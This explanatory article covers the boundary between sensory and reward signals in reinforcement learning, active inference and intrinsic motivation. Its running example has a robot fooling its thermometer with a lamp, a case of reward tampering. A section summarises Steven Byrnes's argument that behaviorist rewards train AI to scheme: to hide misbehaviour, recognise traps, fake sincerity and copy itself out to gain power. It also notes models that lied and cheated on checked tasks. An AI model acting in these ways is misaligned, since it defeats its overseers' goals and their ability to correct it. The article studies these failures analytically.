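# The blurred boundary between sensory signals and reward signals in learning systems

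## Observations, rewards and values in the standard model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Such a system, called an *agent*, tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many trials shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. At each step the agent also receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors or input stream deliver, such as a camera image, a board position or a temperature reading.

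Textbook diagrams show the reward as an arrow separate from the agent's other inputs. In a physical system, the two are harder to separate, because the reward depends on a sensor just as the observation does. The environment contains no reward to measure directly, so a device has to measure something else, such as temperature, and a rule has to turn the measurement into a number. Animals face a similar problem, since a nervous system has to work out from taste, touch and body chemistry whether anything good has happened. Reinforcement learning theory, neuroscience and AI safety research all address how the two kinds of signal relate and what that implies about the goals of a system that learns from them.

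### The loop between agent and environment

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A record of the interaction therefore reads S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. One function describes everything the environment does:

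p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include every feature of the past that affects the future.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

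Here γ, the discount rate, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *value* of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice, a learner uses an estimate of this value, written V(s).

A small example from the same chapter shows how value can differ from reward. An agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of square A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to square A′ on the bottom edge. Any move out of square B gives a reward of 5 and takes it to B′, in the middle. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 8.8 and B a value of 5.3. A's value is lower than its immediate reward because the agent lands where bumps are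 likely, while B's is higher because the agent has a fair chance of reaching A or B again from B′.

An agent can learn such values without knowing p. The method is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate for the state it left with a better-informed one, made of the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

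δ is the temporal-difference error, a form of reward prediction error. It is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the agent expected. The agent then adds a fraction α of δ to V(s). Suppose its current estimates on the grid are 6.0 for A and −1.3 for A′. It leaves A, receives 10 and lands on A′. Then δ = 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) − 6.0 = 2.83, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for A rises from 6.0 to about 6.28. With repetition, the estimate rises to 8.8, where δ is zero apart from rounding. The agent still receives 10 every time it leaves A, but it learns nothing more from it.

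### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has received the state directly. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* mostly limits its treatment of reinforcement learning to this fully observable case, in which the agent sees the state and the reward at each step. Real sensors usually give the agent less information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the states, actions and rewards of an MDP and adds a set of observations, with a probability Z(o | s′, a) of receiving observation o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives o and has to infer s′.

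One way to do so is to hold a belief b(s), a probability for each possible state, and to revise it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has led, and Z then gives more weight to the states that would have produced this observation. In the code of *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, one routine changes the environment's (generally hidden) state and a separate routine draws what the agent perceives. An agent can also skip beliefs and condition on its whole history. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) takes this approach, using the history in place of the state. This makes the number of "states" infinite even when actions and inputs are finite.

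The running example is a robot in a room that starts cold. The robot has a thermometer and two possible actions, and it earns a reward of 1 if the thermometer reads warm. Heating the room subtracts 0.2 from its reward and works with probability 0.9. Holding a lamp to the thermometer subtracts 0.1, always produces a warm reading and leaves the room cold. The thermometer is accurate when no lamp is near it.

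| Action | Probability | Room afterwards | Thermometer reads | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 0.9 | warm | warm | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Heat the room | 0.1 | cold | cold | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Hold lamp to thermometer | 1 | cold | warm | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The state is the condition of the room, and the observation is the reading. The intended objective, what the designers want, is a warm room. Z has to depend on the action here because a cold room gives a warm reading with probability 0 after the robot has tried the heater and 1 after it has used the lamp.

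### The number and the rule behind it

The reward signal and the reward function are easy to confuse because both are called "reward". The reward signal is the number that the learner receives and learns from at a given step. The reward function is the rule that computes such numbers from states, observations or internal activity. "Reward" can also mean the expected reward r(s, a), which is the average reward for taking action a in state s and can be calculated from p. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a can-collecting robot can choose to search when its battery is low. It receives a reward of 1 for each can if the battery lasts, and −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. If the battery has a 0.8 chance of lasting and a successful search yields two cans, then r(low, search) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. The robot never receives a reward of 1 for a search, because each search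 gives it either 2 or −3.

Different reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal. To train a system to balance a pole on a cart, a designer may give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or give −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, and discount future rewards. The two schemes produce very different sequences of rewards, but in both the return is highest when the pole stays up as long as possible.

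In the heater example, the function takes the thermometer reading and the cost of the action as inputs, but not the temperature of the room.

Whether the reward is computed in the agent or in the environment is a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes motors, limbs and sense organs, as well as the computation of the reward, even where it physically happens inside the robot or animal. The agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed, since the boundary marks only the limit of its control. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws a similar line, with the physical sensors inside the environment's state and only their signals entering the agent's "compute core".

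In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) consider whether reward should come from the environment or the agent. They write that reward is, strictly speaking, "an interpretation of the state of the environment". In humans the interpreter is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot, so it may belong to the agent. But an agent with complete control of its rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, and the framework would lose its meaning. (This is the limiting case of wireheading, obtaining high reward by acting on the reward process instead of achieving the intended objective.) They think the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

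The simplification is harmless in a board game with fixed rules. It is more of a problem in the heated room, where the robot cannot arbitrarily rewrite the thermometer's reading but can still warm the thermometer with a lamp. Placing the reward process in the environment does not protect it, because agents act on the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes such models more broadly as "dualistic" because they put the agent outside its world, connected to it only by fixed channels, whereas an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings has no well-defined inputs and outputs.

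### Packing the reward into the observation

Even when observations and rewards are cleanly separated, the theory does not need two channels for them. The best-known case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment, which no computer could run exactly. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as receiving an observation, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward in each cycle. The pair is called a *percept*. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines an environment as a probability distribution over sequences of percepts, given the agent's actions. In Legg and Hutter's temperature example, the possible percepts are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0).

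The full decision rule, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates, shows what is left of the distinction. AIXI considers every computable environment ν, with simpler ones weighted more heavily at the outset. For each possible future it multiplies two things:

[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …] × [ν(eₜ | history, aₜ) × ν(eₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ₊₁) × …]

The agent sums the results over percepts and environments and picks the action with the highest total, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way. Each percept e is a pair (o, r) of an observation and a reward. The reward therefore appears both in the percepts, where it is predicted, and in the first bracket, where it is added up. The observation is only predicted.

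Majeed calls this packing "reward embedding" and notes that, under mild assumptions, it is formally equivalent to a separate reward channel. If an agent receives oₜ and rₜ separately, we can combine them into a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ) and define a function that returns the second entry. Every history of observations and rewards then corresponds to exactly one history of percepts, with the same probability and the same total reward. Each policy therefore has the same value in both descriptions, so the same policies are optimal. Conversely, if an external function assigns rewards to percepts, moving that function into the environment recovers the usual set-up.

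The assumptions are mild. Rewards must be bounded, and embedded rewards must come from a countable set. Rounding each reward down to a multiple of some small ε makes the set finite and alters the problem only by an amount of order ε. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter either. The heater's rewards run from −0.2 to 0.9, and adding 0.2 and then dividing by 1.1 fits them into the interval from 0 to 1 that AIXI uses without changing any decision. The equivalence does require that the agent receive the reward. If an evaluator kept the scores private, writing them into the percept would change the problem by giving the agent information it previously lacked.

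In the heated room, the packed reward adds no information once the robot knows the rule, because the reading and the robot's own action already determine the reward. Someone inspecting the robot's input stream could identify the reward only by knowing which entry is summed to give the return.

### Three jobs for one number

In these models, reward is an input that the agent receives, a signal that changes the agent, and a target that the agent pursues. The mathematics does not require one quantity to fill all three roles, and ordinary designs assign them to different quantities.

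AIXI learns by shifting weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well, so a reward is evidence in the same way as a pixel. An environment that correctly predicted a reward of 0 gains weight just as it would for correctly predicting 1. The fact that 1 is more than 0 matters only in planning. The grid learner's policy, by contrast, takes only the state as input, so it does not act on the reward. The reward affects learning through δ, which can be zero even when the reward is 10. An agent with a complete model of its MDP could plan from r(s, a) before receiving any reward, so reward can be a target without being an input. If an engineer switches learning off and removes the reward channel, the trained policy still acts. The update rule alone does not tell us whether the policy is then pursuing reward or something that accompanied reward in training, because that depends on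 what the training produced.

The boundary between sensory signals and reward signals needs discussing because people often assume that one number can serve as observation, reward and value. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" comes close to building in this assumption, since it holds that everything we mean by goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a *received* scalar signal. Majeed explicitly assumes a version of the hypothesis. He points out that if the people handing out rewards cannot tell two outcomes apart, they have no reason to reward them differently. In the heated room, they can use a thermometer to tell outcomes apart. Majeed leaves cases where the reward fails to match the designer's intentions to separate research on value alignment.

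## How sensory signals are turned into rewards

In the heated room, the air warms the thermometer, which sends out a reading. A rule turns the reading into a 1 or a 0 and subtracts a penalty for the action. The learning algorithm then receives the result, here 0.8, as its reward.

Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, so the agent consists only of the policy, the value estimates and the procedure that updates them. The sensor reading is outside the agent because the robot cannot set it at will; the lamp can move it in only one direction. The rule that turns the reading into a reward is also outside, because the robot cannot change it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the reward computation beyond the agent's control because that computation defines the agent's task.

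In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control of its environment. A robot with full control of the lamp, and perhaps an ice pack as well, can produce any thermometer reading. By the textbook's test, the thermometer would then be part of the agent and could no longer help define the robot's task.

### The critic inside the organism

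The usual reinforcement learning diagram, in which the environment sends the learner rewards, is misleading for animals because nothing in the outside world sends them rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the outside world, and an internal environment, which is everything in the animal's body and brain except the learner. The internal environment includes a "critic" that computes a reward signal from sensations and bodily condition. The learner receives this signal and makes decisions, which the muscles turn into actions. On this view, food is an object in the external environment, and the critic produces a reward signal when the animal tastes it.

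The split bears on an old distinction in psychology between extrinsic motivation, which comes from the consequences of an activity, such as food, and intrinsic motivation, which comes from the activity itself. Rhesus monkeys, for example, will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. The critic computes the rewards for both food and puzzles, and both depend on the external and internal environments, so the two kinds of motivation can't be separated by whether the reward comes from outside or inside. The appeal of food depends on hunger, and the puzzle is an object in the outside world.

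Evolution probably built curiosity into the critic. If puzzles instead became appealing by association with food, curiosity would belong to the learned value estimates, but Singh and colleagues think the evidence is against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Learned rewards also fade unless what they predict keeps occurring, whereas exploration keeps its appeal.

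To study what kind of critic evolution would favour, Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward function:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is an agent's whole history while it learns from r, and F(h) is the agent's fitness, a score such as the number of meals eaten. The average runs over a range of environments. The agent tries to maximise r and never receives F.

Their first experiment put an agent on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat then or lose the food. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step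 life.

The best reward function in that condition gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on whether both boxes were open. It gave −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening a box was therefore penalized less than doing nothing, even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward function "played" with the boxes before food appeared and had already learned the route when it did. Agents with the best reward function based only on eating mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. Too much reward for play also lowered fitness, since some agents kept opening boxes and didn't stop to eat.

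In the second experiment, the agent could observe only part of the state. It was a bird on a three-by-three grid, looking for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and it could detect the worm only on arrival. Each new worm appeared at one of the other two ends. The bird planned as if its current observation were the full state, even though where it had recently looked also held information about where the worm was. Its reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action it had not recently taken in that position.

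| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Mean worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird whose reward was exactly its fitness did far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. Adding a novelty term kept the bird searching, and it found about one worm every 24 steps. Part of the gap arose because the bird always followed its current best plan and chose at random only when plans tied. Singh and colleagues explain the whole effect in a similar way, arguing that a good reward function compensates for the limits of a particular learner. A reward for eating alone would be enough if the bird had a long enough life, a stable world, an adequate view of the state and an algorithm sure to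 find the best policy. The experiments used small grids and hand-picked candidate reward terms, so they are little guide to how large the effect is in animals. They do show that copying the intended objective into the reward signal can be a poor way to achieve it.

### Any sensor reading can take the place of reward

The mathematics of value does not depend on the number being a reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, in *Horde*, built on this in an architecture of many small learners, called demons, that share one robot's stream of sensor and motor data. Each learns the answer to a single question about the world, in the form of a general value function:

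v(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s, actions follow π]

This is the ordinary value formula with the reward R replaced by C, which can be any signal, such as a light level, a motor current or a bump sensor reading. The policy π can differ from the one the robot is following. *Horde* describes the full version, in which each demon has its own policy, reward function, termination function and terminal reward. The termination function lets the sum stop at some event, and the terminal reward adds a final amount there.

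Suppose C is 1 when the robot's thermometer reads warm and 0 when it reads cold, that γ = 0.9, and that the room stays warm once heated. One demon predicts the discounted total of warm readings if the robot always heats. From a warm room the answer is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From a cold room the heater works with probability 0.9 at each step, so

v(cold) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × v(cold)),

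which gives about 9.89. Another demon predicts the same total if the robot always holds the lamp to the thermometer, and its answer is 10. Both predictions are correct, and neither gives the robot a reason to do anything. If an engineer instead lets a demon choose actions to maximise its total, C becomes that demon's reward and the lamp wins. Nothing about the thermometer has changed.

Such predictions are practical on real machines. In a 2011 talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton described a robot learning thousands of non-reward predictions in real time, ten times a second, from a single data stream. The method was "off-policy", meaning the robot could learn about one way of behaving while following another.

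### Rewards made from the learner's own predictions

A reward function can also take the learner's predictions as its input. The simplest curiosity reward pays for surprise. If the agent's model gave probability q to the observation that arrived, the reward is

r = −log₂ q.

An observation the model predicted with certainty gives no reward, and the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit. Separately, the same kind of sensory prediction error can also train the model itself. At first the agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. As its model improves, familiar places stop giving reward and the agent moves on.

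An agent that maximises surprise may watch a television showing random static indefinitely and learn nothing. Every frame surprises the agent, however long it has watched, so the reward never runs out. This is called the noisy-television problem, and it arises with things that nobody can predict.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) turns the problem into a precise test, using a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection" and "play". Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches the machine's display off. Play keeps the display running with random digits and colours, and the agent already knows the rule that generates them. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

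Inspection is better than play for exploration because its records contain more information. The display follows a known rule, so an agent that inspected could use its records and some coin tosses to produce records just like those of an agent that played. The reverse is impossible because an agent that skipped inspection and has heard nothing so far cannot tell a late alarm from no alarm, however it processes its records.

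Surprise rewards nevertheless favour play at every discount rate below 1. The first reading earns two bits in both modes, but afterwards the running display earns another bit at each of its steps, while the dark display earns none. A bonus for rarely seen observations also favours play, at least over 64 steps or more. "Empowerment", a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes, favours play too because the agent can choose the digit on the display.

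The usual fix is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs about the world, which static does not alter. This works for the alarm, but the result depends on how the reward measures change. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, labelled by four unknown bits, and one policy reveals all four bits at once and another reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of absolute changes in probability, the first policy earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Each single bit moves half the probability from one set of worlds to another and earns 1, so the second policy earns 3 in total, more than the first, even though it reveals less. Information gain, which measures the expected drop in uncertainty in bits, gives the first policy 4 and the second 3.

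Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain is always higher for policies that explore strictly better, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each some probability. With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. In the alarm example, every policy has the same undiscounted total of two bits, because the average uncertainty eventually fades even without inspection. The theorem also describes policies that already maximise the reward, so it doesn't establish whether a learner would find them.

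### Judging success from internal state

Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's model but not on whether the agent has achieved anything. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) uses the agent's model to judge achievement. The agent receives the environmental reward as part of its observation, as in AIXI. It keeps an internal state that summarises its history, chooses its own goals, and decides when to declare a goal finished. Because it cannot see the true state to check whether it has reached the goal, an internal model gives a degree of satisfaction σ between 0 and 1, based on the goal, the action, the new observation, and the internal state before and after.

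The agent then computes an internal reward from the environmental reward r:

r̄ = [(1 − d) + dσ]r + d(1 − σ)r_min

Here d is 1 if the agent declares the goal finished and 0 if it carries on, and r_min is a penalty. Suppose the goal is a warm room and r_min = −1. The robot has heated the room, received a reward of 0.8 and is 95% confident that it reached the goal, so σ = 0.95. Declaring success gives it 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.71. If it used the lamp instead and has learned that lamps don't heat rooms, σ is 0 and declaring success gives it −1, even though it received 0.9 from the environment.

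This only partly solves the problem with the lamp. The robot still gets 0.9 from the lamp at every step as long as it declares nothing finished. In Murphy's main version, the internal reward teaches the agent to reach goals and recognise when it has done so, while the policy that picks goals and actions is trained on the environmental reward. The satisfaction model also has to learn from something other than itself, because, as Murphy points out, using σ as its own target would provide no learning signal. It could learn, for example, from a label from the environment, from hindsight, or from a belief about the hidden state combined with a definition of the goal.

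### Reward functions that take thoughts as input

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers this choice of inputs critical. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a model trained on human judgements that scores a chatbot's text. Non-behaviorist reward functions also depend on what happens inside the learner. Curiosity rewards are non-behaviorist, and by this definition so is Murphy's internal reward.

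Byrnes thinks human social instincts belong in the second group. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of someone who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The pleasure comes at that moment, without any new observation. Fear shows why evolution might build brains this way. Genes can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not one for a spider known to be behind the sofa. If only the visible spider triggered the penalty, a person could avoid it by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain generalises from the seen spider to the thought of one before it computes the reward, so the thought itself becomes unpleasant.

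Byrnes's argument against behaviorist rewards starts from the fact that they cannot detect every violation. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for lying and getting caught. Oversight will sometimes miss a violation, which is then rewarded. Training therefore supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", and Byrnes expects a capable learner to end up with the former. He calls the result scheming, in which the system acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something drastic, such as copying itself out of the laboratory to gather money and power. An escaped copy would help with almost any goal that the reward had instilled.

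Byrnes argues that if developers offer a system fake opportunities to misbehave and punish it for taking them, it learns to recognise traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open. Existing chatbots trained on human feedback do not seem to want to launch coups, which Byrnes attributes to the weakness of that kind of reinforcement learning and to their having gained most of their abilities by imitating text. He is less reassuring about models trained on automatically checked tasks, which had already lied and cheated by 2025.

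One commenter on the essay argued that rewards cover a limited stretch of time, so power-seeking would be reinforced only if it brought reward within that stretch. The commenter thought the right conclusion was "this might happen", not "this is doomed". Byrnes answered that an agent able to plan is not confined to the time span of its training, and mentioned his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan. The commenter also objected that overseers only need to be good enough that the system cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the system would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it.

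The most damaging objection is that the argument applies to any imperfect reward function, including one that monitors thoughts. A system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to hide outward misbehaviour. Byrnes partly agrees. He accepts that his pessimism extends to curiosity rewards, and he says the essay's main weakness is that it does not explain how the argument would fail for the better kind of non-behaviorist reward. He does establish that a reward function cannot treat two cases differently if its inputs are the same in both. Whether training on such a function produces a schemer depends on how the learner generalises, and on that point he relies mainly on analogies with people.

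### What a single reward signal can express

Whatever its inputs, a reward function outputs a single number, and the reward hypothesis holds that a sum of such numbers can express any goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether the hypothesis covers every goal, though they don't reject it. Some values may not be comparable. It is unclear, for example, how to measure happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, on a single scale. The hypothesis also rules out some ordinary attitudes to risk.

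In 2023 Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They took goals to be preferences over outcomes, and counted a reward function as expressing them if it eventually ranks policies in the same order. As Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem, a Markov reward function (one that ignores earlier history) can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

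| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
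| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step before A and B multiplies the difference in their value by the discount γ |

Simple goals can violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with a third in the same proportion should not change which one is preferred. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) considers an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food at a 2% risk, hiding brings nothing at no risk, and the budget is 1%. Foraging exceeds the budget, so hiding is better. But mixing each option with an equal chance of hiding reverses the order, because foraging half the time brings 5 units at a 1% risk, which is better than always hiding. A scalar reward always allows a best policy that involves no randomness, but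 here the best policy is to choose randomly between foraging and hiding with equal probability.

Other goals cannot be captured by a Markov reward function, which depends only on the present state and action. For example, a robot might patrol two corridors in turn, with an owner who accepts either side of the corridor as long as the robot keeps to the same side in both. To rank left–left above left–right, the reward function must give more reward for left in the second corridor, but to rank right–right above right–left, it must give more for right. It cannot do both, though a reward function that also depended on the side taken in the previous corridor could. Abel and Ho report a general theorem that every finite environment of the standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can separate from the rest.

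At a March 2026 discussion of the "dogmas" paper, reported by Hadi in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Michael DeWeese made a practical case for reward. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that applies to both walks and apples. Apparent violations of the axioms might then come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. That would explain why people behave inconsistently, but the animal with a risk budget would still have no scalar reward that expresses its goal.

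The theorem is also limited to preferences over histories of the agent's experience, so it covers a preference for warm rooms only if warm and cold rooms lead to different histories. They do when the robot holds the lamp, because its history includes its own actions. If a visitor held the lamp unseen, the robot could have exactly the same history in a warm room and in a cold one, and every reward function defined on that history would give the same reward in both.

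## Prediction errors and preferred observations

Each new reading in the robot's history can be used to check the last prediction as well as to compute rewards. In self-supervised prediction, a system predicts its next observation and then uses the observation that arrives as the training target, so nobody has to score its output. Language models do most of their early learning this way, with the next piece of text as the target.

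Suppose the heated room has three thermometers. The robot predicts 18, 20 and 25 degrees, then reads 19, 20 and 22. Its sensory prediction error, observed minus predicted, is (1, 0, −3). The first prediction was one degree too low, the second was right and the third was three degrees too high. A learning rule can use this error to correct each output by the right amount in the right direction.

Now suppose the robot receives only a score, equal to minus the sum of the squared errors. The score is −10. Errors of (−3, 1, 0) would give the same score, so the robot cannot tell which prediction to change or whether to raise or lower it. It has to vary its predictions and see whether the score improves.

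A reward evaluates only the action taken. A robot that receives 0.8 for heating the room does not learn what reward it would have received for turning on the lamp. The temporal-difference error δ is also a single number about that one action. Sensory prediction errors provide detailed information about how to improve predictions, but no basis for preferring 20 degrees to 5.

### Goals as predictions

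Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, puts a system's goals into its predictions. If a system predicts 20 degrees and measures 17, it can remove the error by lowering its prediction or by heating the room. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes perception as changing beliefs to fit observations, and action as changing the world and therefore the observations. For the system to heat the room, something has to stop it from lowering its prediction instead. Control engineers would use the term "set point" for a prediction that the system cannot revise.

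The theory measures the mismatch with a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The first term is the *surprise* of observation o, the quantity that the simplest curiosity reward is based on, here with a natural logarithm. In the second term, Q(s) is the agent's belief about the state, and P(s | o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

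Suppose the thermometer is right 90% of the time and the robot starts out thinking a warm room and a cold room equally likely. The thermometer reads warm. If the robot keeps its 50–50 belief, F is 1.20. If it updates to the correct belief, a 90% chance that the room is warm, the second term becomes zero and F falls to 0.69. This is the surprise, −ln 0.5, which the robot can't reduce by changing its belief further.

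Planning concerns readings that have not arrived yet, so the agent scores each action by its *expected free energy*. One common version is

G(a) = −E[ln C(o)] − I(s; o)

Actions with lower expected free energy are better. C(o) is a distribution that gives preferred observations a high probability, and the average is over the observations the agent predicts after action a. I(s; o) is the information the agent expects to gain about the state. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the two parts instrumental value and epistemic value. Other versions also include what the agent expects to learn about its own model, such as how often the heater works.

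The preference term behaves like a reward. If C gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1, then ln C is −0.11 for warm and −2.30 for cold. The difference is about 2.2, so this preference affects the first term as a reward 2.2 higher for warm than for cold would. The difference rises to about 4.6 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and is zero when the probabilities are equal.

### Warm readings and warm rooms

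If C is a preference over thermometer readings, the lamp satisfies it. Ignoring the penalties for the actions, the average of ln C is −0.11 for the lamp and −0.33 for heating, which fails one time in ten.

The information term favors heating. The robot does not know in advance whether the heater will work, so the reading after heating is informative, and this is worth 0.33. The reading after using the lamp gives no information, because the robot already knows that it will be "warm" and that the room will be cold. With a preference of 0.9 for "warm", heating therefore scores higher than the lamp, but not because it warms the room. A heater that never failed would only tie with the lamp, and even with the current heater, the lamp scores higher once the preference for "warm" exceeds about 0.96.

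The agent can instead have a preference C(s) over states, which it infers from its observations. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write the expected free energy for this case as

G(a) = KL[Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)] + E[H(o | s)]

The first term, called *risk*, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The second, *ambiguity*, is the uncertainty that remains about the observation once the state is known. In the heated room, ambiguity is zero for both actions.

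| Preference for "warm" | Preference over | G for heating | G for the lamp | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | readings | 0.00 | 0.11 | heating |
| 0.99 | readings | 0.14 | 0.01 | lamp |
| 0.9 | room states | 0.00 | 2.30 | heating |
| 0.99 | room states | 0.14 | 4.61 | heating |

With a preference over states, a stronger preference for warmth makes the lamp look worse instead of better.

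An identity in the appendix of Da Costa and colleagues shows where the two kinds of preference part:

risk over states = risk over observations + E[KL[Q(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | o)]]

P(s | o) is the distribution over states that an observation would imply if states occurred as often as the agent prefers. Q(s | o, a) is the distribution the agent infers, knowing what it did. The paper treats the last term as roughly zero, on the assumption that agents can accurately infer states from observations, and this justifies placing preferences on observations. The approximation fails in the lamp example. Suppose the robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room and 0.05 each to a cold room and a cold room with a lamp at the thermometer. Using the lamp then has a risk of about 3.0 over states but only 0.05 over readings. The approximation therefore omits nearly all of the penalty, even though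 the robot has inferred the state perfectly.

A preference over states guides the robot well only if its model is accurate. If the robot uses a model in which every warm reading means the room is warm, it will predict a warm room after using the lamp and rate that action as highly as before.

### The dark-room objection

If organisms act to minimise surprise, they should apparently settle in a dark, silent room, where every observation is predictable. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise, because such a life has limited appeal.

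The standard reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, which a dark room lowers, from their surprise given the agent's model, which includes innate expectations such as being fed and hydrated. A robot in a cold room can forecast every reading, but if its fixed preference gives "cold" a probability of 0.1, each reading has a surprise of 2.30 under that preference, compared with 0.11 for a warm one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about species, noting that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might.

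The reply succeeds, but it moves the explanation into the prior. A human who follows the rule "minimise surprise" leaves the room and a bat that follows it stays, so the rule alone cannot explain why either goes where it does. If evolution supplied the prior, as advocates suggest, then evolution played the same role that Singh and colleagues give it when they ask which reward function an animal should have.

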